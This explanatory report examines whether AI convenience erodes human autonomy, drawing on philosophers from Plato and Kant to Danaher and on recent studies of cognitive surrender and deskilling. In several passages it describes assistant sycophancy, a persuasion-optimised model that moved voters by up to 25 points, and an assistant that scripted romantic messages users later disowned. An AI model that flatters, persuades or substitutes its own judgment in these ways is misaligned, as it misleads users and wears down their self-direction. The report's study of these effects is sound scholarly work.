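# Whether AI-enabled comfort and convenience erode human autonomy and independent thought

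## What autonomy, independent thought, comfort and convenience mean

The debate over AI and human autonomy concerns whether people who hand mental work to machines lose some of their ability to think for themselves and direct their own lives. It continues an older argument about technology and comfort. Critics held that people with plenty of pleasure and little hardship would grow passive, and defenders replied that saved labour leaves people more time for what they care about. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions and do tasks in conversation, make the question more important because, unlike a washing machine, they can save people the effort of thinking, for example by drafting an apology, comparing candidates or recommending a career.

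Two further disputes depend on the answer. The first is whether people lose power by relying on AI. Those who have stopped checking what a machine gives them may be easier to steer, whether by AI systems or by the companies and governments that run them. Some researchers worry less about a sudden takeover than about *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step. The second is how much independent thought people had before AI. If most people already took their opinions from neighbours, parties and employers, AI has less independent thought to erode than its critics suppose.

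In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly set up, estimated that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. By December, ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones by OpenAI's count, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These figures measure reach rather than reliance, since a weekly user may have asked for only one recipe. The panel describes the evidence on how this use affects autonomy as still emerging.

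### Autonomy as self-rule

In its plainest sense, autonomy is the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research on AI risks, calls it a capacity for self-rule and divides it into authenticity, agency and competence (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026, section 2.3.2). Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are her own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out her choices. Competence covers understanding, planning and self-regulation. It supports the other two because someone who does not understand a choice can neither endorse her reasons for it in an informed way nor carry it out well.

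A person can lack any one of these and still have the others. A prisoner may know exactly what she values but have almost no way to act on it. The victim of a romance fraud acts freely, and often resourcefully, but from a motive the fraudster created. A man may truly want to retire at sixty, and have nobody stopping him, but be unable to understand his pension statement.

Philosophers usually draw the boundary a little differently. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2025) separates autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns whether a person can act without constraint, and autonomy concerns whether the desires that move her are her own. By that standard, the agency in Bengio and colleagues' scheme is partly freedom. The entry also separates basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from ideal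 autonomy, which few people or none may reach. Asking a chatbot to word an email does not take away anyone's basic autonomy. If it did, others would have grounds to decide for that person, as they do for a young child. It is more plausible that heavy use moves people further from the ideal, or weakens their autonomy in one part of life, as addiction does for a smoker who governs the rest of her affairs well.

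The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained what makes a desire one's own by pointing out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also wish that the craving did not move her. On Frankfurt's account, she acts freely when she wholeheartedly wants to act on the desire that moves her. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers later adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Gerald Dworkin, who held a similar view, later dropped the requirement that a person identify with her desires. He required instead, among other things, that she be able to ask whether she does. On these *endorsement accounts*, a person loses autonomy when she keeps turning to an AI assistant against her own considered wish (Frankfurt), or when she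 can no longer ask herself whether she wants to live that way (Dworkin). She does not lose autonomy by delegating a great deal if, on reflection, she is glad to do so.

The standard objection is that manipulation or oppression may have produced a person's approval of a desire as well as the desire itself. Checking that approval by a still higher judgment starts an infinite regress. Defenders usually reply that the person must also have acquired her desires, and her standards for judging them, in an acceptable way. This is probably the most important repair to the theory for AI, because an assistant may help form the standards by which someone judges its help. If it does, her satisfaction with that help is weak evidence that she is autonomous.

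*Relational accounts* hold that autonomy depends on a person's relationships with other people. The best-known collection of these views is *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that the name contrasts them with theories that presuppose an "atomistic" self, one that forms its purposes apart from everybody else. Modest versions hold that people acquire and keep the capacities for self-rule through their relationships. Stronger versions, which Stoljar, Paul Benson and Marina Oshana have defended, also require that others not constrain a person as she forms her desires and plans. If a wife defers to her husband in everything and sincerely approves of doing so, an endorsement account can count her as autonomous, but a strong relational account does not. Applied to AI,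 a relational account would count it as a loss, even for a person content with the arrangement, if the friends and colleagues who used to argue with her dropped out of her decisions, or if she came to depend on a service whose owner could change its advice at will.

Strong relational accounts risk reserving the word "autonomous" for ways of life the theorist approves of. Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that accounts which make autonomy depend on social conditions lead to perverse conclusions, including when they are used to limit paternalism (to decide when others may overrule a person for her own good). A critic who tells a billion contented users that they are not self-governing faces the same difficulty.

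### Thinking for oneself

Independent thought means holding a view because one has weighed the reasons for it. It differs from originality, which means having new ideas, and from dissent, which means disagreeing, though people often confuse them. A student who works through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is thinking independently, even though people have accepted the conclusion for two thousand years. Someone who opposes every government proposal is dissenting, but may not have weighed any reasons for doing so. One can also think independently while relying on others, as long as one has some reason to trust them, such as a doctor's record with earlier patients.

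This makes independent thought hard to measure. An experiment that counts how many different ideas a group produces measures originality, and one that counts how often people disagree with a majority measures dissent. Both give only indirect evidence of independent thought. If a thousand people ask an assistant the same question and accept the same answer, they may have stopped thinking, or they may all have checked the answer and found it correct.

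People can appear not to think independently for different reasons. In an *information cascade*, they copy the choices of those who went before them and ignore what they privately know. In *rational ignorance*, they choose to stay uninformed because the effort of learning outweighs the benefit, as when a voter skips the details of a tariff bill that her single vote will not decide. In *preference falsification*, social pressure leads them to state views in public that they do not hold, though they may still think for themselves.

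### Comfort and convenience

Comfort is pleasure, security and freedom from discomfort. Convenience is saving time and effort on something one already wants done. The two often occur together, but software that fills in an expenses claim is convenient and gives little pleasure, while a ten-season television series is comforting even though it takes up time.

The case against comfort is mainly that it weakens motivation, because people who feel well enough stop wanting things to change, or lose the will to put up with the unpleasantness that self-direction sometimes involves. The case against convenience is mainly that it reduces practice and choice, because a person who no longer does something may forget how, or may stop noticing that there was a decision to make. Evidence that entertainment leaves citizens politically active would count against the first argument but would not affect the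 second.

AI assistants offer convenience through speed, and comfort partly through *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Convenience also makes the problem, if it is one, hard to treat. Bengio and colleagues point out that people may delegate to AI precisely because it is convenient and practical. Any rule that makes them work unaided therefore takes away some of the benefit and goes against what they want.

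Newer products are harder to fit within the definition of convenience. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that act without a prompt. Mediasat reported that they monitor connected email and calendars and flag changes the user may have missed. This is useful, but it gives the agent some part in deciding what the user wants done, whereas older tools only helped her do it.

### Three meanings of erosion

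People who claim that AI erodes autonomy may mean that users lose an ability, keep it but stop using it, or use it on beliefs and wishes that someone else has shaped. Each claim needs different evidence.

A lost ability is the easiest to test for, because one can take the machine away and compare the person's performance with what she could do before. Abilities are usually lost through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task, which is called *deskilling*. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of AI support. Whether a lost skill matters for autonomy is a separate question. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) does not count forgetting how to navigate by the stars as disempowering once one has GPS.

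That test misses an ability that someone has but doesn't use, because the person performs well when the assistant is removed. The problem appears only while the assistant is present. The psychologist Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. A related term, *automation bias*, means the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. Cognitive surrender can happen even when the person sees no contrary evidence.

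*Cognitive offloading*, by contrast, means giving a mental task to an outside aid while staying in charge of the reasoning, as a cook does with a kitchen timer or an engineer with a calculator. Bengio and colleagues define it more broadly, as delegation that reduces a person's cognitive engagement and with it their ability to act autonomously, which makes the harm part of the definition. The narrower meaning suits this report better because it leaves open whether a given act of offloading does any harm.

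The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished the capacity to govern oneself from the actual condition of self-government. Someone who surrenders every decision keeps the capacity but lacks the condition, so whether she has lost autonomy depends on which of the two is meant. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom wrote the paper as researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built a measure around this difference. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. In one of their examples, someone who cares about a forest is short of time and asks an AI to draft her public comment on a plan to clear it. The draft misstates her position. She could have written an accurate comment herself, so she has lost no capacity, but the comment in her name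 works against her values.

The third meaning is the hardest to establish. A person may reason carefully from premises that somebody else chose for her, and neither a skills test nor a record of how carefully she checks answers would reveal it. Sometimes there is no manipulator. An *adaptive preference* is one that has adjusted to fit what is available, so that the person is content with a narrowed choice, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Somebody who struggles to make friends, settles for a chatbot's company and then sincerely says she prefers it may have such a preference, or she may simply like it better. Her report alone cannot show which is true. Researchers would also need to know what she wanted before and what she would choose if friends were easy to find.

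### A tax form, a message and a vote

Suppose that a woman uses an AI assistant three times in one evening. First she asks it to fill in her tax form. If she used to do the form herself and in five years no longer can, she has lost an ability. Many people never had that ability and paid an accountant instead. Most endorsement theorists would see little threat to her autonomy, since few people's deepest values involve tax deductions. She is offloading the task if she reads the form through before signing, but surrendering if she signs without looking, and she is still legally responsible for any false entry. The third kind of erosion is marginal here, unless the assistant gradually shifts her sense of what it is decent to claim.

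Next she asks for a reply to her partner, who has written that he feels neglected. She knows how to write to him and has done it for years, but she isn't using her own judgment about what she feels and what she owes him, which the message is supposed to express. Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found an extreme form of this pattern. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, the assistant supplied word-for-word romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and users appeared to send them with little or no change. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Such regret is close to what would count as a loss on Frankfurt's account, because the person disowns the act on reflection. But many people who borrow a phrase for an apology presumably mean it. Transcripts rarely show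 what a user values or does afterwards, so the researchers could mostly rate only the *potential* for disempowerment.

Last, she asks how to vote. All three kinds of erosion could occur here. After asking for several elections, she might be unable to compare two party programmes, or she might be able to but not bother. Or she might compare them carefully, using priorities she had picked up from the assistant's earlier answers. The last possibility has some laboratory support. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an experiment in which a model optimised for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. An ordinary assistant might have far less effect, or might instead flatter the opinion she already held.

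The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Practice would restore a lost skill, and a prompt to look again might be enough for an unused one. Neither helps much if her priorities have shifted, because she would check the assistant's recommendation against the new priorities and find that it fits.

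## The argument that comfort and convenience weaken self-direction

People who think that comfort and convenience weaken self-direction often treat two arguments as one. The first is that comfort weakens the wish to govern oneself, and the second is that making less effort weakens the ability to do so. A person can lack either the wish or the ability without lacking the other. A retired judge on a cruise may have excellent judgment but no wish to use it, while a new citizen may very much want to vote well but have no practice in comparing party programmes.

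### Comfort and the wish to govern oneself

In numbered steps, the argument about comfort is:

1. People who get security and pleasure with little effort come to care about little else.
2. People who care about little else stop taking part in decisions about their own lives and their common affairs.
3. Somebody else then makes those decisions for them.
4. A person whose decisions others make does not govern herself, even if she is content.

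If all four claims are true, people can lose their self-government without anybody forcing them. The first three are factual, and researchers could find evidence against them, for example that comfortable people stay ambitious or keep voting and complaining. The fourth is philosophical, and under endorsement accounts of autonomy it is false for someone who has thought about the arrangement and is glad of it.

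The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville described the danger in *Democracy in America* in 1840. After visiting the United States, he had feared that democracies might come to suffer an oppression like that of the ancient world. After five more years of thought, he was just as worried but pictured the oppression differently. It would be milder than a Roman emperor's but reach further into private life, and it would "degrade men without tormenting them". The state would act as its citizens' guardian, seeing to their security, arranging their pleasures, managing their main concerns and keeping them in permanent childhood.

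Comfort is only part of his explanation. The citizens he describes also live apart from one another, absorbed in family and friends, and because they are all roughly equal, none is strong enough to resist the state alone. A comfortable people with busy local councils and associations would not fit the description, and Tocqueville recommends such bodies, along with a free press and independent courts, as protection. He therefore gives only partial support to the claim that comfort makes people passive. (His worry about the pressure of majority opinion is a separate one.)

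Tocqueville thought freedom in small matters was more important than freedom in great ones, if people could be sure of having either without the other. He argued that control over great matters affects people only occasionally, while interference in small ones affects everyone daily, until they give up exercising their will. He did not think elections would fix this, because choosing a ruler every few years is too little practice, and people who have lost the habit of running their own affairs will choose badly. If this argument applies to AI assistants, help with daily emails and shopping lists is a bigger concern than the occasional question about how to vote. The comparison is imperfect because Tocqueville's citizens cannot escape the petty rules they live under, whereas a user asks for help with an email and can ignore the draft.

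In *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley (1932) imagined rulers who keep people content for the sake of social stability, using a drug called soma, teaching during sleep and a scientifically bred caste system. In a foreword added in 1946, he wrote that a really efficient totalitarian state would not need to coerce its people, because they would love their servitude. But he didn't think comfort alone could produce that love. He argued that economic security was necessary but that people quickly take it for granted. The rulers would also need better techniques of suggestion that start in infancy, a way of matching each person to a suitable job, a safer and more pleasant substitute for alcohol, and eventually eugenics. This counts against the first premise, because Huxley's rulers would not need conditioning if comfort were enough to make people stop caring about anything else.

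In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), Huxley believed that the real world was moving towards the society in his novel faster than he had expected. Drawing on research into animal and human behaviour, he claimed that rewards control people better than punishment does in the long run. His example was the Soviet Union's scientists and engineers, whom the state paid well and left fairly free as long as they kept away from politics. He also thought that impersonal forces were driving much of the movement towards the novel's society, and that commercial and political organisations that had learned to manipulate people were helping it along.

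He put population growth first among these forces, expecting it to cause scarcity, then unrest, then dictatorship. He called it a fairly safe bet that within twenty years every overpopulated poor country would be under totalitarian rule. India is a counterexample, since its voters in 1977 removed the government that had suspended their civil liberties. Even if the forecast had come true, it would have given little support to the argument about comfort, because the dictatorships would have arisen from hardship.

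The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse applied the argument to rich democracies in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He held that advanced industrial society produces both goods and the desire for them. He called a need "false" if particular social interests impose it on people and satisfying it keeps toil and injustice going, even if it makes them happy. On this view, a worker who watches the same television programmes and visits the same resorts as his boss has been won over to a society he might otherwise want to change.

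The American media critic Neil Postman made the comparison between Huxley and George Orwell famous in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985). Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes a state that rules by surveillance, pain and censorship. Postman wrote that Orwell feared people who would ban books, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one. He thought Huxley had described America better, because television had turned news, politics and religion into entertainment. Huxley himself made a less sharp distinction, and saw the Soviet system as a mix of rewards for people near the top and punishment for most people below.

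### Whether anyone intends it, and whether the contented are wronged

These writers disagree about whether anybody has to plan the loss of freedom. In Huxley's novel, the rulers plan it. Tocqueville's citizens want both to be led and to feel free, so they elect their guardians, who mean well. In Marcuse's account, some people profit from the system, but it does not need a central planner. Postman blamed the nature of television more than the motives of the people who ran it.

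What could be done about weakened self-direction depends on its cause. If a small group is manipulating everyone else, exposing or removing the group may help. If people are getting roughly what they asked for, little would change even if voters replaced every official or users switched to a rival assistant.

All four writers think contented people can have lost something, but it is harder to say whether anyone has wronged them. Huxley's novel is the easiest case, because the rulers conditioned people from infancy to like their place. That conditioning is objectionable even on an endorsement account, provided the account requires people to have acquired their desires in an acceptable way. The character who protests most, the Savage, grew up outside the system.

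Tocqueville objects that people gradually lose the ability to think, feel and act for themselves, and so fall below the level of humanity, even though nobody has implanted their taste for small pleasures. That is a judgment about what a human life should contain, and someone who does not share it can reply that she likes her life. Marcuse tried to avoid such a judgment by saying that people must decide for themselves which of their needs are true. But he added that they can decide only once they are free from manipulation. This makes his theory very hard to test, because a follower of Marcuse can treat a contented person's disagreement as a symptom of manipulation.

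Postman's version of the argument is probably the easiest to defend against someone who is happy as she is, because he was mainly concerned with public debate. Even if a viewer is satisfied with how she spends her evenings, her vote affects other people. This leaves open whether entertainment makes citizens worse informed or less active.

### Judgment and practice

The argument about effort has different premises:

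1. People develop judgment by using it and lose it if they stop.
2. Convenient tools and services let them get results without using it.
3. When an easier way is available, most people take it.
4. They do not make up for the lost practice elsewhere.
5. A person whose judgment has weakened is less able to govern herself.

Every premise here is a factual claim except the last, which is close to true by definition if competence is part of autonomy. Writers who make the argument often leave out the claim that people do not make up for lost practice, although the conclusion depends on it. An accountant who stops adding up columns by hand, for example, may spend the time deciding whether the figures make sense, which takes more judgment.

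Plato gave the oldest well-known version of this argument in the *Phaedrus*. Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers King Thamus the art of writing and promises that it will improve his people's memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will do the opposite, because people will trust marks on a page instead of exercising their memory, and will seem wise because they have read a great deal without being taught. He adds that an inventor is too fond of his own invention to judge it well. Socrates also complains that a written text cannot answer questions and only repeats the same words. This complaint does not apply to an AI assistant, which can explain itself and respond to objections, and is if anything closer to the live conversation that Socrates preferred.

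In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, Immanuel Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He called it self-incurred when its cause is a lack of resolve and courage, not a lack of understanding, and he blamed laziness and cowardice for keeping most people immature. His example was someone who reasons, "I need not think, so long as I can pay," and relies on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for choosing a diet.

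In Kant's account, people first choose to accept guidance because it is easy. Their guardians then tell them how dangerous it is to think for themselves. Eventually they become unable to do so, because they have never tried, and they grow fond of the condition. Kant was still fairly hopeful. He described people as incapable only for the time being and expected that a public free to argue would slowly enlighten itself.

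Kant does not quite settle who is to blame for people's immaturity. He calls it "self-incurred", but also says they were never allowed to attempt anything else. The term fits the women of his time especially badly, because he counts all of them among those who fear maturity, although Prussian universities admitted almost none. The same question comes up with AI. Kant's remedy, resolve, suits users who stop thinking because they are lazy. It is less reasonable to tell users to be braver if companies design assistants in a way that discourages thinking.

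In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how people lose skills when automation takes away their practice. She wrote about operators who monitor automated factories and aircraft and take control when something fails. An experienced operator brings an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills, especially timing, decline without use, so an expert may perform like a beginner after years of only monitoring. Knowledge suffers too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average.

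Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on skills their operators had gained by running them manually, and that later operators would never have those skills. Similarly, a student who has used an assistant since her first essay never learned to write without one, so she can't recover that ability the way someone who once wrote her own reports may be able to.

Supervising a machine is also poor practice. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even full attention would not solve another problem, which is that designers install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator whether its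 decisions are right. A person who asks an AI assistant about a contract because she doesn't understand contracts is in much the same position.

Running a control room is very different from running one's life. Bainbridge's paper is a short review, and many of her examples involve fast action under pressure. She thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers, and someone choosing a pension usually has weeks. She also mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. One anecdote proves little, but it suggests that people may keep doing a task themselves, even when automation is easier, if the skill gives them pride or status.

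In *The Tyranny of Convenience*, the American law professor Tim Wu (2018) extended the argument to ordinary consumers. He wrote that older inventions, such as washing machines, saved physical work, while a newer wave that began around the Sony Walkman of 1979 saves people the mental effort of choosing how to express themselves. He thought the result was paradoxical, because a service that lets everyone customise a page in the same easy way makes people more alike.

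Wu makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that convenience overrides what people want. He says he prefers to brew his own coffee but rarely does, because instant is so easy. If he wishes he were not so easily tempted, this is a small loss of autonomy on Frankfurt's account. An economist might answer that he would rather have the extra ten minutes, and the example doesn't rule that out. The second claim is that difficulty is part of being a person, so climbing a mountain differs from taking the tram even though both end at the summit. This is a claim about value, and someone who only wants to see the view can reasonably reject it.

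Wu's factual suggestions are less secure. He proposes that young people's impatience with queues may help explain why few of them vote, but young Americans voted at low rates well before they could skip queues by buying concert tickets on a phone. He also gives evidence against his own thesis when he notes that people already choose inconvenient activities, such as woodwork and long-distance running, as hobbies. Wu wants people to choose difficulty somewhat more often, without giving up convenience.

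The Irish philosopher John Danaher combines the two arguments in "The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency" (2019). A *moral agent* can be responsible for their actions, while a *moral patient* is someone whose interests others should respect. Every adult is both. Danaher argues that as machines do more, people will become less able and less willing to act as responsible agents and will mostly receive benefits. This could happen even if the machines are neither hostile nor very intelligent. He thinks it matters for whole societies because liberal democracy presupposes citizens who can answer for their choices. His prediction depends on the factual premises, in particular that people won't find new things to be responsible for.

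### What critics think is new about AI

Two theoretical papers apply these arguments to AI assistants. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) proposes that people gradually give up autonomy in return for information and help, without noticing because each exchange is so small. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen et al., 2026) places more emphasis on product design. Both papers concern a habit that builds up over time, whereas Shaw and Nave's cognitive surrender can happen in a single exchange.

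The first difference critics see is that AI can replace a whole line of reasoning. Margondai and colleagues argue that writing took over memory and the calculator took over arithmetic, but both left judgment to the user. A person with a calculator still had to decide what to add up and what the total meant. An AI assistant can select the figures, add them up, interpret the result and recommend what to do. Xu and colleagues worry most about beginners, who may accept an answer because it reads well and so never build the knowledge they would need to judge the next one. In 1983, Bainbridge similarly wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they took it in without thinking.

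Critics also point out that AI adapts to its user. Unlike a book, an assistant with a memory can learn what a particular person tends to ask for and accept. Margondai and colleagues argue that each exchange can improve the system's model of the user while giving her less practice. They acknowledge that this does not apply to systems that keep nothing about their users, though they expect most products to move towards memory and personalisation. It seems doubtful that adaptation must weaken anyone, since a good tutor also learns a pupil's habits and uses them to set problems that are slightly too hard.

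Xu and colleagues blame designers' belief that the best product is the one that takes the least effort to use. To measure how common this belief is, they used a language model to sort 1,223 research papers on AI and human-computer interaction published between 2023 and early March 2026. They classed 67.3 per cent of the 2026 papers as favouring low-effort use. Papers defending human control over thinking fell from 19.1 per cent in 2025 to 13.1 per cent in early 2026, while papers on improving autonomous agents reached 19.6 per cent. These figures describe research papers, not how companies design products or how those products affect users. The 2026 figures also cover little more than two months.

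Wu later described a different commercial motive in a Columbia Magazine interview, *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’*. He said the ideal business now supplies almost everything customers want, so they never have to leave. Small nuisances, such as retyping a card number, are enough to keep people where they are. He expects companies to use emotional attachment to AI for the same purpose, and he considers this manipulative.

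Making an assistant effortless to use can conflict with keeping people on it longer, though critics tend to treat the two as one incentive. An assistant that answers in one line saves effort and ends the conversation, while one that flatters the user may prolong it. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from a longer conversation and has to pay for the computing. It does want users to renew, which gives it a reason to make them reliant on the service but also to give them good answers. The incentive critics describe is real, but its effect on users' judgment depends on how the company charges and what its customers will pay for.

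Margondai and colleagues describe an end point called *preference inversion*. A person has reached it if she prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it to a reasonable standard herself, and denies or plays down the loss. Someone who admits that she can no longer do long division and sees no reason to relearn it does not qualify, because she does not deny the loss. This definition improves on the older writers by offering a way to distinguish a contented person who has lost something from one who has made a sensible trade. But somebody still has to decide what standard is reasonable, and if a user says that the skill was never worth much, an observer needs an independent reason to call that denial.

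### The objection that every new tool raised this alarm

Defenders of AI reply that people had the same fears about earlier technologies, and they ask why AI should be different. Thamus feared writing, and others later made similar complaints about the printing press, the calculator and the search engine. Margondai and colleagues accept that these inventions changed who or what did the mental work without causing the collapse people feared.

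The earlier critics may have been right about the skills themselves. People who can write things down probably do memorise less, as Thamus warned. Few readers today could recite a long epic, and hardly any of them mind, because writing gave them law, science and novels. The objection is better put as a claim about scale, that people lost particular skills but their general ability to think survived or improved.

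Earlier tools left the reasoning to the user, which answers the objection that people have coped with losing skills to technology before. The loss of mental arithmetic turned out to be bearable, but that does not show that the loss of judgment would be, because people use judgment to decide which losses to accept. The usual list of false alarms about technology is also somewhat selective. Writing and calculators are on it because people now regard them as harmless, while television and social media, which are still debated, are usually left out.

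But critics overstate the reply when they say that nothing before AI could take over a person's judgment. Kant complained in 1784 that books, pastors and doctors were doing it. A prince with a confessor, a secretary and a steward could hand over about as much of his thinking as any user of ChatGPT. AI may change the price most, since anyone with a phone can now get a service that only the rich could once afford. That still matters, because a society can probably survive a few people who leave their thinking to others more easily than a whole electorate that does. The history of people who had staff is therefore relevant, and it does not obviously show that they all lost the ability to think.

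The critics' claim about scope also concerns what an assistant can do rather than what people let it do. Someone may use one only to fix her spelling, or may argue with it for an hour. If most people do the important reasoning themselves, AI is closer to a calculator in practice than its abilities suggest.

Existing studies do not settle the matter. Margondai and colleagues list findings on navigation, essay writing and medicine that point towards skill loss, but they call the pattern "convergent rather than conclusive", because several of the studies are preprints or show only correlations. They propose following matched groups of people with and without AI help and regularly testing everyone unaided. Their theory predicts that unaided performance will hold up for a while as people delegate more and then drop sharply, whereas simple skill decay should produce a steady decline.

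They add that such a study must look at individuals, because averages can hide sudden drops. If three people each score 90 and then fall suddenly to 40, one after six months, one after twelve and one after eighteen, their average falls to about 73, then 57, then 40. With several hundred people who drop at different times, the average could look like a gentle slope even though each person's score fell suddenly.

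This study would distinguish a sudden loss from a gradual one, but a calculator might cause either. To decide between the critics and the defenders, researchers would need to test people on something they had not delegated. If AI is like the calculator, a person who lets it write her reports should get worse at writing reports but stay just as good at spotting a weak argument in a conversation or a newspaper. If the critics are right, she should get worse at both. Researchers would also have to record what she did with the effort she saved, since she may have spent it on harder problems.

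Researchers could test the other supposed differences by randomly assigning some people an assistant that remembers them and others the same assistant without a memory. If both groups lost the same amount of skill, or neither lost any, adaptation would be a poor reason for treating AI as a special case. To test Bainbridge's worry about later generations, researchers could compare students who have an assistant from their first lesson with students who get one only after learning to do the work alone.

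Testing how well people perform without AI would not test the argument about comfort, because a person could do well on every such test and still have stopped caring who runs her life. To test it, researchers would have to give people real decisions, such as how their housing association should spend its budget, and see whether those who had used an obliging assistant for a year were more willing than others to let somebody else decide.

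## The argument that delegation leaves autonomy intact or enlarges it

Some defenders of delegation reject the critics' assumption that a person thinks less when AI takes over part of a task. They argue that the machine can become part of how she thinks, so she hasn't given up any of her thinking. Others accept that she does less of the task, but say she can direct her life as well as before, or better, because she gains time and options. Philosophers have paid more attention to the first argument, but the second better supports the claim that delegation is compatible with self-direction.

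### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking can happen partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers argued that if people would count a process as thinking when it happened in someone's head, they should also count it when part of it happens on a screen.

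They then made a similar claim about beliefs, which the philosopher Brie Gertler considers the more contentious part of their argument. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the stored information does the same job for both of them.

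They listed four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a belief needs the fourth feature. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting. A person who consults an AI assistant on her phone all day comes fairly close to that description.

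But an assistant usually lacks the fourth feature, because it composes answers that the user has never seen before. Otto can reasonably accept what he reads in his notebook because he put it there himself. Someone who automatically accepts an answer she has never considered is doing what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Automatic acceptance would therefore help an assistant qualify as part of her mind, but it also makes the assistant bad for her independent thought. An assistant resembles Otto's notebook when it finds last year's blood-pressure readings among her own notes, but not when it tells her whether to forgive her sister.

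Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a separate category for work with generative AI, between creation that a person directs from within and extended cognition. A wedding speech might belong there if the best man writes one line, takes the next from an AI assistant and changes the third to match, because he has steered the speech without intending all of it.

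Clark later added that the organism, and above all its brain, remains the core of an extended mind and is currently its most active part. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review article that quotes this passage, raises the reverse possibility, that a machine's thinking could extend into people. An office worker who passes an assistant's questions on to her colleagues and pastes in their replies may be closer to that case than to Otto's.

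Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that a device can be part of a person's mind, their argument doesn't show that delegating to it preserves her autonomy. A compulsion to check the front door ten times is entirely in a person's head, yet hardly anyone would call her autonomous when she acts on it. An assistant could likewise be part of someone's mind without her being in control of it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) apply extended cognition to AI in education and still warn that AI is likely to reduce students' mental activity. Clark and Chalmers's argument does rule out the simple objection that a thought cannot be a person's own if a device helped to produce it.

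If an assistant is part of its user's mind, tampering with it is also more serious, because a company that changes the assistant overnight alters part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who mistakenly wrote "51st Street" in his notebook, and they count this as the twin's own false belief. They suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

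### Danaher's reply on degeneration

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), Danaher took a more favourable view of delegation than he did a year later, when he warned that automation could turn people into passive recipients of benefits. He was writing about tools such as Apple's voice assistant Siri and apps for particular tasks, so most of his examples are narrower than what people now ask of ChatGPT.

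He began with the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people learn to do more things without thinking about them. Whitehead compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which needs fresh horses and should wait for a decisive moment. Danaher built an argument for AI assistants from this:

1. Mental effort is hard and limited, so effort spent on trivial matters leaves less for important ones.
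2. It is good for people to have the time and ability to think about important matters.
3. AI assistants reduce the effort that people spend on trivial matters.
4. It would therefore be good to hand more mental work to AI assistants.

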